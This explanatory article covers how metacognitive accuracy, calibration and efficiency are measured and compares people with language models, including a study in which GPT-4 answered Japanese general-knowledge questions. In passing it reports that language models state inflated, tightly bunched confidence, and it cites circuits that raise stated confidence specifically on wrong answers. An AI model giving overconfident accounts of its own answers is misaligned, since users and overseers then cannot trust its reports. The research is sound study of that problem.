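# Accuracy and metacognitive efficiency in people and AI on matched tasks: why they can come apart

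## What do accuracy and metacognitive efficiency measure?

One agent can answer more questions correctly than another but be worse at telling which of its own answers are right, even though both abilities seem to draw on the same knowledge.

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. Psychologists usually study it with a pair of tasks. In the type-1 task, a person answers a question or tells stimuli apart, for example by judging whether a striped patch tilts left or right. In the type-2 task, the person rates how likely that answer is to be correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both tasks, so researchers can compare them with people using the same procedure.

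The procedure yields four different scores:

- Accuracy is the share of type-1 answers that are correct.
- Calibration is the match between the level of stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers.
- Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.
- Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity relative to what the agent's type-1 performance makes possible.

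Everyday phrases like "it knows what it knows" could refer to any of the last three. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) argued that researchers often conflate overall confidence with sensitivity, and described ways to measure them separately. Most of the tools below come from that line of work.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and says "90% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it rated at 90% were correct. But it gives its ten mistakes the same rating as its correct answers, so the ratings can't help find the mistakes and the agent has no metacognitive sensitivity. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) compares this case to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

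Confidence ratings can also have high sensitivity but poor calibration. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe an agent that reports 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. Its sensitivity is perfect because anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error, but its calibration is terrible because the answers it rates at 99% are never correct.

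To compute calibration error, we group the answers by stated confidence, square the gap between the stated confidence and the share correct in each group, and average over all answers. The constant agent scores 0. If the 100%/99% agent also gets 90 of 100 questions right, its error is 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098. Computer scientists more often report the expected calibration error, which uses the same groups but averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones.

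A single overall score can hide the difference. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability judgements, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The agent with constant confidence scores 0.090, and the agent whose ratings identify every error scores slightly worse, at 0.098.

Poor calibration, where stated confidence doesn't match the actual proportion of correct answers, is also easier to fix than poor sensitivity. Someone who notices that the 100%/99% agent says "99%" only when it is wrong can relabel "99%" as "0%", which makes its ratings perfect. The constant agent gives every answer the same rating, so no relabelling can make its ratings distinguish correct answers from errors, which is what sensitivity measures.

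### Type-1 performance and d'

Assessing how good confidence is *given* type-1 performance requires a good measure of type-1 performance. Percent correct is a flawed measure because it depends on both the ability to tell two things apart and a habit of favouring one response. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, separates the two.

In the tilt task, the theory assumes that each patch produces internal evidence that falls somewhere on a line from "left" to "right". Noise makes the evidence vary from trial to trial, so left-tilted patches produce one bell curve of values and right-tilted patches produce another. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "right" whenever the evidence falls on the "right" side of it. d' (read "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d' of 0, the curves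 coincide and the observer can only guess.

Nobody sees the curves directly, but two observable rates are enough to work out d'. The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patches that the observer calls "right". The false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patches that the observer wrongly calls "right". Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99.

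An observer who sees 100 patches of each kind might say "right" to 84 of the right-tilted ones and 16 of the left-tilted ones. Here d' = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2, and accuracy is 84%. A second observer, biased toward saying "right", might have 93 hits and 30 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 81.5%, but d' is still about 2, because this observer sees the patches equally well and only has a worse criterion.

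If an observer has no such preference and both tilts are equally common, accuracy depends only on d'. It equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/2, which is 69% correct for a d' of 1 and 84% for a d' of 2.

### The type-2 ROC curve

Fleming and Lau point out that the correlation between confidence and correctness, the obvious measure of sensitivity, also changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Two people with equal insight would get different scores if one tended to give higher ratings than the other.

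The usual remedy is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which treats each confidence level in turn as a possible dividing line. Suppose the unbiased observer above, with 168 right answers and 32 wrong ones, rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (guessing) to 4 (certain). The data are invented.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers at this level or higher | Share of wrong answers at this level or higher |
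|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 43 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 43 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 29 | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The strictest cutoff counts only a rating of 4 as "confident". By that cutoff, the observer was confident in 32% of the right answers (the type-2 hit rate) and 6% of the wrong ones (the type-2 false-alarm rate). If ratings of 3 also count, the rates rise to 57% and 22%. Each row gives one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The type-2 ROC curve joins these points, starting from (0, 0).

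The area under this curve, the type-2 AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 168 × 32 = 5,376 such pairs. The right answer got higher confidence in 3,867 of them, counting ties as half, so the type-2 AUROC is 0.72. The agent who always says 90% scores 0.5, which is chance, because all its pairs are ties. The 100%/99% agent scores 1.0. Only the order of the ratings matters, so adding ten points to every rating on a percentage scale doesn't change the type-2 AUROC as long as no rating would exceed 100%.

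### Why sensitivity needs a correction, and how meta-d' supplies one

Whether an AUROC of 0.72 is good or bad depends on how well the observer did on the type-1 task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs a two-choice task purely by guessing. This person will be right half the time by luck. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes the correct answers from the errors, so no amount of introspective skill could tell them apart.

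The limit loosens gradually away from this extreme. For an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision and adds no noise, confidence depends only on how far the evidence fell from the criterion. When d' is small, right and wrong answers both come mostly from evidence near the criterion, so their confidence ratings overlap heavily. When d' is larger, more of the right answers come from strong evidence, while the errors still come mostly from evidence near the criterion. The ratings then separate right answers from wrong ones better, even though the observer has not become more insightful.

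Task accuracy has a large effect on type-2 AUROC. An unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 1 gets 69% correct and has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.66. With a d' of 2, it gets 84% correct and has an AUROC of about 0.80, although it uses the evidence equally well in both cases. Two agents could therefore differ by 0.14 on this scale and be equally good at judging their own answers. This is why Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that an apparent gain in metacognitive sensitivity may simply reflect a gain in task performance.

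One way around the problem is to adjust the difficulty until everyone performs equally well. This is practical with striped patches, because an experimenter can raise or lower their contrast, but much less so with a fixed set of trivia questions. The alternative is to use a measure that corrects for differences in performance.

Meta-d', developed by Maniscalco and Lau, is the d' an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. In signal detection theory, d' and the criterion determine the whole shape of an ideal observer's type-2 ROC curve. Each value of d' has its own curve, and the curves do not overlap. Researchers can therefore find the ideal curve that best fits the ratings and take its d' as meta-d'. Software does the fitting, usually by maximum likelihood or with a Bayesian model.

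For the table above, the best-fitting ideal curve belongs to a d' of about 1.5. The observer's answers show a d' of 2, but the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with 1.5. Because meta-d' and d' share the same unit, one can be divided by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

Here the M-ratio is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Roughly speaking, the confidence rating reflects three quarters of the evidence that was available for the decision. At an M-ratio of 1, it would reflect all of it.

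An ideal observer with a d' of 1 has a lower type-2 AUROC than the observer from the table (0.66 against 0.72) but a higher M-ratio (1 against 0.75). The observer from the table therefore has better metacognitive sensitivity, and the ideal observer has better metacognitive efficiency. The AUROC is more useful to a user who wants to know which answers to double-check, while the M-ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well an agent evaluates its own evidence.

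Values above 1 are also possible because, as Servajean and Servajean note, extra information can arrive between the answer and the confidence rating. For example, people sometimes press a key and immediately realise it was the wrong one, so their rating reflects information that wasn't available when they answered. None of these measures is flawless. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures and found that many still depend strongly on task performance.

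### Open-ended questions and normalised metacognitive information

The M-ratio requires a two-choice task, with two kinds of stimulus, two responses, and bell-shaped noise around each kind of stimulus. Answers to a question like "What is the largest lake in Japan?" are correct or incorrect, but they don't fall into two categories like "left" and "right", so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to compute d'. Researchers can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but Servajean and Servajean caution that the assumptions behind meta-d' may then fail, and some researchers decline to use it that way.

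The assumption of bell-shaped noise is a separate problem when the questions test general knowledge. People often either know a fact or have no idea, so their confidence falls into two clumps instead of a smooth spread. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters with an agent that gets 70% on two-choice questions because it knows 40% of the answers for certain and guesses the rest. It has full confidence in what it knows and 50% confidence in its guesses. Its type-2 AUROC is 0.79, while an ideal observer with bell-shaped noise would reach about 0.67 at the same accuracy. The agent scores above the signal detection model's ideal because its uncertainty is distributed differently, not because it has extra insight into its own answers.

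Dayan proposed a family of measures that do without the bell curves. They start from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is counted in bits. If an agent is correct with probability p, the uncertainty about whether any given answer is correct is

H(correctness) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 1. Learning the agent's confidence should reduce the uncertainty. To find out how much remains, compute the same entropy separately for the answers at each confidence level, then average the results, weighting each level by how often the agent used it. Call that average H(correctness | confidence). The reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and dividing it by the starting uncertainty gives

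normalised metacognitive information = [H(correctness) − H(correctness | confidence)] / H(correctness)

Researchers write this as meta-I2r or meta-J2r. A value of 0 means that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct, and 1 means that confidence predicts this perfectly.

Dayan works through one participant's data from a tilt experiment that Shekhar and Rahnev reported in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*. On the easiest patches, this person got 855 of 998 trials right, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was right. Dayan split the confidence ratings into high and low. High-confidence answers were right 415 times out of 420, leaving 0.093 bits, and low-confidence answers were right 440 times out of 578, leaving 0.793 bits. The weighted average is 0.499 bits, so knowing the confidence rating removed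 about 0.094 bits, or 0.16 of the original uncertainty.

A score of 0.16 is therefore not as bad as it looks, because scores near 1 are out of reach for anyone whose confidence rests on the same noisy evidence as the answer. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer with a d' of 1 removes 0.052 of 0.89 bits of uncertainty, a score of about 0.06. The imperfect observer in the table above, with an M-ratio of 0.75 but a d' of 2, scores about 0.10. Normalised metacognitive information therefore corrects for performance less fully than the M-ratio does, because it adjusts for how much uncertainty there was to remove but not for how much of it the evidence could have removed. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that is reliably *more* confident when wrong from one that is reliably more confident when right, which is a good reason to report the type-2 AUROC alongside it.

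However, the measure applies in the same form to two-choice, four-choice and open-ended questions, because it needs only a record of which answers were correct and how confident the agent was in each. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) used it on all three formats to compare people with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

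All these measures require a confidence rating. People report a number when the experimenter asks, so there is little doubt about where the rating comes from. With a language model, researchers must choose where to get it.

Researchers can ask the model in the same way, and it will write something like "85%". Steyvers and Peters call this explicit confidence. They call confidence implicit when an outside observer infers it and the model never states it. Researchers can infer it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. For open-ended questions, researchers can have the model produce an answer, ask it whether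 that answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

According to Steyvers and Peters, studies have consistently found that confidence derived from a model's token probabilities tracks accuracy more closely than the confidence the model states. A model can therefore have usable information about its likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. A low type-2 AUROC from stated confidence may mean that the model had no information about its own correctness, or that it had some and expressed it badly.

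It also makes published figures hard to compare. Steyvers and Peters illustrate sensitivity with two type-2 AUROC values. GPT-3.5 scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, with confidence measured from token probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.83 on short-answer trivia, with stated confidence, after extra training in giving confidence. Because the model, questions, training and kind of confidence all differ, we can't attribute the difference in scores to any one of them.

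Stated confidence is a closer match than token probabilities for comparisons with people, because token probabilities can't be read from a human participant. Yoshizawa and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 report their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and Servajean and Servajean prompted their models for a rating from 1 to 5. Comparing stated confidence tests both whatever signal the agent has about its own answer and how it turns that signal into a reported number.

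## How can the more accurate agent be worse at judging its own answers?

An agent's answer and its confidence rating can depend on different parts of the same evidence. In the tilt task, the answer depends only on which side of the criterion the evidence fell, while a good rating also depends on how far from the criterion it fell. If something distorts the agent's information about that distance after it has answered, its ratings get worse but its accuracy doesn't change.

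Two invented agents show what this looks like in the scores:

| | Agent H | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy, with no response bias | 69% | 84% |
| meta-d' | 1 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 0.5 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Type-2 AUROC that the evidence would allow | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Agent A gets many more answers right than H, but its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than H's do. A is therefore worse at judging its answers only relative to the evidence it had. If its meta-d' were slightly lower, at 0.8, its type-2 AUROC would be about 0.63 and its ratings would be worse than H's in absolute terms too, although it would still get 84% of its answers right.

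Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to end up like A, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Noise between the answer and the rating

The simplest way to produce A is to start with an ideal observer with a d' of 2 and add random noise to the distance before it becomes a rating. The added noise needs a standard deviation about 1.1 times that of the noise already in the evidence, which lowers the type-2 AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.66. The agent still gets 84% right because the noise is added after it has answered.

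The evidence for this kind of noise in people comes from models of their confidence ratings. Shekhar and Rahnev, whose tilt experiment supplied Dayan's worked example, had 20 people judge 2,800 patches each and rate their confidence on a continuous scale from 50% to 100%. They modeled the noise as movement in the cut-offs between ratings, so a person might need very strong evidence to report 90% on one trial and somewhat less on the next. In the best-fitting model, the strictest cut-offs moved most from trial to trial. This model fit better than one with fixed cut-offs and one in which all the cut-offs move by the same amount.

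This is still an inference, because researchers can't directly observe a cut-off moving. Shekhar and Rahnev list other things that could make ratings less informative, including fatigue, arousal and a tendency for confidence on one trial to carry over to the next.

Researchers can measure the noise more directly in a language model by asking it to rate the same answer again in a fresh prompt, without the earlier rating. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, did this for two model families on 100 general-knowledge questions. Rewording the request changed the rating by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite this noise, stated confidence separated correct answers from errors well, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. These figures are imprecise because the models made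 only nine and eight errors.

### Ratings squeezed into a few high values

Suppose an agent has A's evidence and adds no noise, but uses only two ratings, 90% for the 17% of answers with the weakest evidence and 95% for the rest. Under the signal detection model, it would give the higher rating to 88% of its right answers and 56% of its wrong ones. Its type-2 AUROC would be 0.66, the same as A's, because so many pairs of answers are tied.

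But its meta-d' would still be 2, because the two ratings give a single point on the type-2 ROC curve, and that point lies on the ideal curve for a d' of 2. A squeezed scale therefore lowers the type-2 AUROC and normalised metacognitive information, but not necessarily the M-ratio. If the agent gives every answer the same rating, researchers can't estimate meta-d'.

Across several datasets, Shekhar and Rahnev found that people's M-ratio falls as the cut-off for a "high" confidence rating gets stricter. People who give high ratings freely have a lenient cut-off, so their M-ratio may overstate their efficiency.

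Two studies give direct evidence that language models squeeze their ratings into a narrow range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their answers from 0 to 10. The ratings often clustered near the top, and some of the smaller models mostly gave 8 or 10. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions (3 to 9 billion parameters) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence did.

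Not all language models give nearly every answer the same rating. Meyer and colleagues' models reached a type-2 AUROC above 0.93, which they could hardly have done with such uniform ratings.

### Confidence built from different cues

A confidence rating can also depend on information that had no bearing on whether the answer was right. If this information varies from question to question, it lowers the M-ratio just as random noise does. But unlike noise, it shifts the rating for a given question the same way every time, so asking for the rating again won't expose the problem.

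People use many cues of this kind. For example, they may treat a fast decision as a sign of a correct one, which is only sometimes true. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) reviews experiments in which a larger font made people more confident that they would remember a word, and a brighter picture made them more confident that they would remember a face, with no change in how much they remembered. A cue can therefore affect a confidence rating without affecting the answer. But these experiments mostly measured average confidence, so we can't tell from them how much such cues reduce metacognitive efficiency.

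Acting on a decision apparently gives people extra cues that help them judge it. According to Fleming, people's confidence ratings often distinguish correct from incorrect decisions better when they give them after acting than before. Using magnetic pulses to disrupt the brain area that prepares the action makes the ratings less informative.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for language models. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later face a choice about that answer. It was then shown its answer and could either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstain with "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the rating predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to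 it.

Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, confidence ratings on a labelled scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for confidence from token probabilities. The labelled ratings predicted commitment better than correctness in all eight combinations, by a median of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

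Stated confidence in these models seems to include something like a readiness to stand by the answer, which only partly follows whether the answer is right. If a model simply abstains whenever its confidence is low, its rating would predict abstention very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test whether the rating contained anything more, Kumaran removed the part that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model committed to its answer, but its relationship to correctness fell to near chance. In one model, Kumaran also shifted an internal signal linked to the stated rating, and this changed how often the model abstained.

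Experiments on the internal workings of language models also suggest that the rating is a separate step from the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that replacing a model's internal activity with an average partly disrupted the stated rating at two positions in the text and had no effect at a control position. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), simple statistical models could predict both stated confidence and token-probability confidence from the same internal activity, and the two predictions were largely independent. Each kind of confidence seems to capture only part of the information in a shared internal state.

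Reading out everything in the richer internal state studied in *Causal Evidence* would not have made the model good at spotting its errors. That state separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from token probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) comes close to the view that a model contains the information needed to identify its wrong answers but reports it badly. Probes of a forecasting model's internal activity recovered a well-calibrated probability that the stated forecast distorted. However, that result concerns calibration, not how well the probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

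### Training that rewards sounding sure

After learning to predict text, most chatbots get extra training to follow instructions and give answers people like. If people prefer confident answers, this training could raise the confidence that chatbots state. Humans face a similar incentive, because overstating confidence can be a good way to influence a group, as Fleming points out.

Training would lower an agent's efficiency, making it more like A, only if it raised confidence in shaky answers more than in solid ones, so that their ratings overlapped more. Raising all ratings equally would harm calibration but not efficiency.

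The closest evidence shows harm to calibration but not to efficiency. Zhang and colleagues compared instruction-trained models with their base models. The expected calibration error of stated confidence was higher in the instruction-trained models (0.287 against 0.191). But the correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities was, if anything, slightly higher in those models (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance). Instruction training also changes many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding models for sounding sure.

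*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites mixed findings. One group found that models trained with human feedback can state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities, although still too high. Another identified circuits in language models that inflate stated confidence specifically on incorrect answers. Such inflation would lower metacognitive efficiency, but the finding doesn't establish whether a reward for sounding sure created those circuits. This mechanism has the weakest support of those discussed here.

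### How efficiency can exceed 1

So far, information has only been lost between the answer and the rating, but it can also be gained. Suppose agent H answers after one glimpse of the patch, then gets a second, equally good glimpse and bases its rating on both. Its accuracy stays at 69% because it can't change the answer. Its type-2 AUROC rises from 0.66 to about 0.80, the value an ideal observer with a d' of 2 would reach. H's meta-d' and M-ratio would both be close to 2.

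The brain is still processing what a person saw when they respond, so they may judge their answer using evidence that arrived too late to affect it. Drescher, Van den Bussche and Desender (2018), in *Absence without leave or leave without absence*, asked 63 students which of two circles contained more dots. The average M-ratio was 0.78, but several students had a meta-d' above their d'. If late evidence explains this, it should happen most in people who answer quickly, because they leave more evidence unprocessed. Students who responded faster did have higher M-ratios (the correlation between response time and M-ratio was −0.39).

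Another explanation, from Drescher and colleagues, is that motivated students may have both answered faster and rated their confidence more carefully. Estimation error probably contributed too, since each student did only 200 trials. Experiments that deliberately supply the late evidence are more convincing. In one that Fleming describes, people judged the direction of moving dots, then saw more dots before rating their confidence. Stronger late evidence raised their confidence in correct answers and lowered it in wrong ones.

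It is less clear how often this happens when nobody supplies the extra evidence. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, cites several studies that question whether people routinely use late evidence. An M-ratio above 1 therefore doesn't establish that a particular person used extra information.

### Evidence that accuracy and efficiency separate in people

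If efficiency depends on steps that the answer doesn't need, damage to those steps should lower efficiency without lowering accuracy. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven patients with damage near the front of the brain, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. Participants decided which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A program adjusted the difference in the number of dots to keep everyone's accuracy about the same.

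The prefrontal patients got 65.9% right and the healthy group 64.6%. The two groups needed a similar difference in dots to reach this accuracy, and their average confidence was similar. But the patients' M-ratio was 0.46, about the same as agent A's, compared with 0.88 in the healthy group. The temporal-lobe patients scored 0.84, so brain damage in general doesn't explain the result.

On a word-recognition task, the same prefrontal patients had an M-ratio of 1.04, against 1.09 in the healthy group. This makes it unlikely that they misunderstood the rating scale or didn't bother with it. The damage made them worse at judging their answers about what they had seen, but had much less effect on how well they judged their answers about what they remembered.

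Seven patients is a small group, and their injuries extended into neighbouring areas, so the study gives little evidence about exactly which tissue matters. Fleming and colleagues also acknowledge that judging perception might be the more demanding of the two tasks, in which case damage to one shared system could produce the same pattern. Neither problem affects the main point, that people can lose efficiency while their accuracy stays the same. Experiments on healthy people also support this point. According to Rahnev, temporarily suppressing parts of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses typically left accuracy and average confidence unchanged, but often changed how closely confidence tracked accuracy from trial to trial.

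One explanation Fleming and colleagues offer for why this damage lowers efficiency is that the front of the brain helps keep the cut-offs for each rating stable over time. That fits Shekhar and Rahnev's model, in which ratings lose information because the cut-offs vary. The lesion study can't confirm this explanation because it measured how much efficiency fell, not which step failed.

The patients were only about as accurate as the healthy group. A study of ageing comes closer to the contrast between A and H but is harder to interpret. Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, tested adults aged 18 to 84 on a task in which one striped patch stood out from the others in one of two brief displays. Among the 53 people in the analysis, d' rose with age (a correlation of 0.47) and the M-ratio fell (−0.38). Meta-d' also fell slightly, but not statistically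 significantly (−0.17, p = 0.22).

The rise in d' was the clearer of the two changes, but Palmer and colleagues caution against giving it much weight. Their program held accuracy near 70% for everyone, and they excluded five people who scored below 65%, which left only a narrow range of performance. They suggest that the program may have overcompensated and made the task slightly easier for older people. The share of correct answers, if anything, fell with age. The study reasonably supports the conclusion that older adults' ratings captured less of the evidence behind their answers, but it gives little support to the idea that they saw the patches better.

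### Higher confidence is a different effect

Psychologists also use "dissociation" in another sense. In Rahnev's review, a confidence-accuracy dissociation occurs when people are more confident on average in one condition than in another, but no more accurate. The noise that makes A inefficient mostly cancels out over many trials, so it usually doesn't produce this difference, and the difference can occur without any loss of efficiency.

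The best-studied example involves stimulus energy. Experimenters strengthen the evidence for the right answer while also strengthening the evidence for the wrong answer or making the stimulus more variable. They might overlay a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating, ask which has the higher contrast, and then raise the contrast of both. With the right settings, accuracy stays level, but people usually become more confident.

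This can happen with no loss of efficiency, as in agent H. Its two evidence curves have centres 1 unit apart and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the energy might put the centres 2 units apart and raise the standard deviation to 2, leaving d' at 1 and accuracy at 69%. But if H reports high confidence whenever the evidence falls more than 1 unit from the criterion, the share of high-confidence answers rises from 38% to 66%. Within each condition, the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so the M-ratio stays at 1. Even if a researcher pooled detailed ratings from the two conditions, H's type-2 AUROC would fall only from 0.66 to about 0.65.

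In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) tested whether this simple account is enough, using convolutional networks, which are AI systems that classify images. The usual explanation for the effect in people is that they attend to the evidence for their choice and ignore the evidence against it. The networks don't have this bias built in, because their confidence comes from the same output signal as their answer.

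The researchers trained 25 copies of each of three network designs to judge tilt and set the images so that accuracy was about 70% at every energy level. In all three tilt experiments and all three designs, confidence rose with energy. The researchers could also look at the evidence inside the networks, which nobody can do with a person, and they found that the two curves had moved further apart and become wider, as in the example of H. This shows that the effect doesn't require a special bias in how confidence is computed, though it doesn't prove that people work the same way.

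However, the networks differed from people when judging whether a set of coloured patches was redder or bluer on average. Higher energy made the networks more confident, whereas earlier experiments had found that it made people less confident.

Shekhar and Rahnev also found a case in which d' and meta-d' moved in opposite directions. When they raised the contrast of one tilt and kept the other fixed, d' increased. Meta-d' rose on trials where the network chose the tilt with the raised contrast, but fell on trials where it chose the other. People show the same pattern. Each network design reproduced it in two of the three experiments, and the researchers don't yet know why the third was different. These networks have no separate reporting step that could add noise, so a gap between d' and meta-d' can also come from how the evidence is distributed.

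## What happened when people and GPT-4 answered the same questions?

Yoshizawa and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 the same general-knowledge questions about Japan and found a contrast similar to the one between the invented agents H and A. GPT-4 got more questions right, but overall its confidence ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than people's did.

### The experiment

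The researchers used two of their accounts on the social network X to recruit 87 Japanese speakers, whose average age was 46. Each person answered 60 questions on an online form and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 answered the same questions in Japanese 87 times through OpenAI's API. The researchers left its randomness setting at the default, so its answers could vary from run to run.

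The questions came in three formats, with 20 questions in each. Here is one of them in all three:

- **Two choices:** Is Lake Biwa the largest lake in Japan in terms of area, yes or no?
- **Four choices:** Which lake has the largest area in Japan: Lake Biwa, Lake Saroma, Kasumigaura or Nakaumi?
- **Open-ended:** What is the largest lake in Japan?

People answered the open-ended questions first, before seeing any options. A pure guess is right half the time with two options, a quarter of the time with four, and almost never on an open-ended question. The researchers borrowed the idea of varying uncertainty from studies of animals, which can't report confidence in words. Those studies make a task more uncertain and check whether the animal's behaviour changes. Here, the researchers checked whether confidence ratings changed.

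### Accuracy and average confidence

| Format | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, GPT-4 | Mean confidence, people | Mean confidence, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 0.73 | 0.87 | 72% | 95% |
| Four choices | 0.73 | 0.88 | 70% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 0.52 | 0.78 | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people in all three formats, but it was also overconfident in each, by 8 to 15 percentage points. People's average confidence stayed within 4 points of their accuracy. Both did worst on the open-ended questions, where people's confidence was at least 14 points lower than in the other two formats. GPT-4's accuracy was 9 or 10 points lower on these questions, but its confidence was only 2 to 4 points lower.

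These averages mostly concern calibration. Assessing sensitivity requires comparing each agent's confidence in its right and wrong answers. People's average confidence was 74% to 78% when they were right, depending on the format, and 36% to 57% when they were wrong. GPT-4 averaged 96% when it was right and between 85% and 99% when it was wrong. The same group had already noticed GPT-4's high confidence in its errors in a preliminary report, *Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2024).

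### Similar correlations with different slopes

The researchers also checked in two ways whether confidence was higher where accuracy was higher. Only one of these checks showed a clear difference in correlation between people and GPT-4.

The first way is to compare questions, by averaging accuracy and confidence on each of the 60 questions over all 87 people and, separately, over GPT-4's 87 runs. The correlation between average accuracy and average confidence was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. As a group, people were much less confident on the questions that most of them got wrong. GPT-4's average confidence was above 75% even on questions it never got right. A typical person's confidence would follow the difficulty of the questions less closely than the group's average does, because averaging over 87 people removes a lot of individual noise.

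The second way is to compare agents, checking whether the people (or runs) with higher accuracy also reported higher confidence. The correlations were 0.53 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4, which is not a significant difference. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that GPT-4 would show no such correlation.

However, a correlation only measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on how steep the line is. Suppose three agents get 60%, 70% and 80% of their answers right. If their average confidence is 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1. If it is 94%, 95% and 96%, the correlation is still 1, but a 10-point difference in accuracy now goes with a 1-point difference in confidence. The two quantities are related by

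slope = correlation × (standard deviation of confidence / standard deviation of accuracy)

GPT-4's confidence rose less steeply with accuracy than people's did, despite the similar correlation, because its confidence varied so little. The paper's means and standard deviations imply that 10 extra points of accuracy went with about 5.7 extra points of confidence in people and 1.8 in GPT-4, which fits the difference in slopes the paper reports.

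GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 is also less impressive than it looks. The slope test used three data points per agent, presumably one for each format. GPT-4 was less accurate and slightly less confident on open-ended questions, and the published averages suggest that this difference between formats accounts for nearly all of its correlation. Within a format, higher-scoring runs seem to have been hardly any more confident. That isn't surprising, because all 87 runs used the same model and differed only by chance, while the 87 people knew different amounts. Among people, about half of the correlation remains within formats.

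### Separating right answers from wrong ones

With all formats combined, the average type-2 AUROC was 0.76 for people and 0.63 for GPT-4. The gap was proportionally larger for normalised metacognitive information, which was 0.21 for people and 0.097 for GPT-4. For this measure, the researchers split each agent's ratings into "high" and "low" at whichever cut-off made the ratings most informative. At people's average accuracy, there are about 0.92 bits of uncertainty over whether an answer is right, and their ratings removed 0.19 of them. GPT-4 was right more often, so there were only about 0.63 bits of uncertainty over its answers, and its ratings removed 0.061. Choosing the best cut-off after seeing the data inflates the scores somewhat, but the researchers did this for both people and GPT-4.

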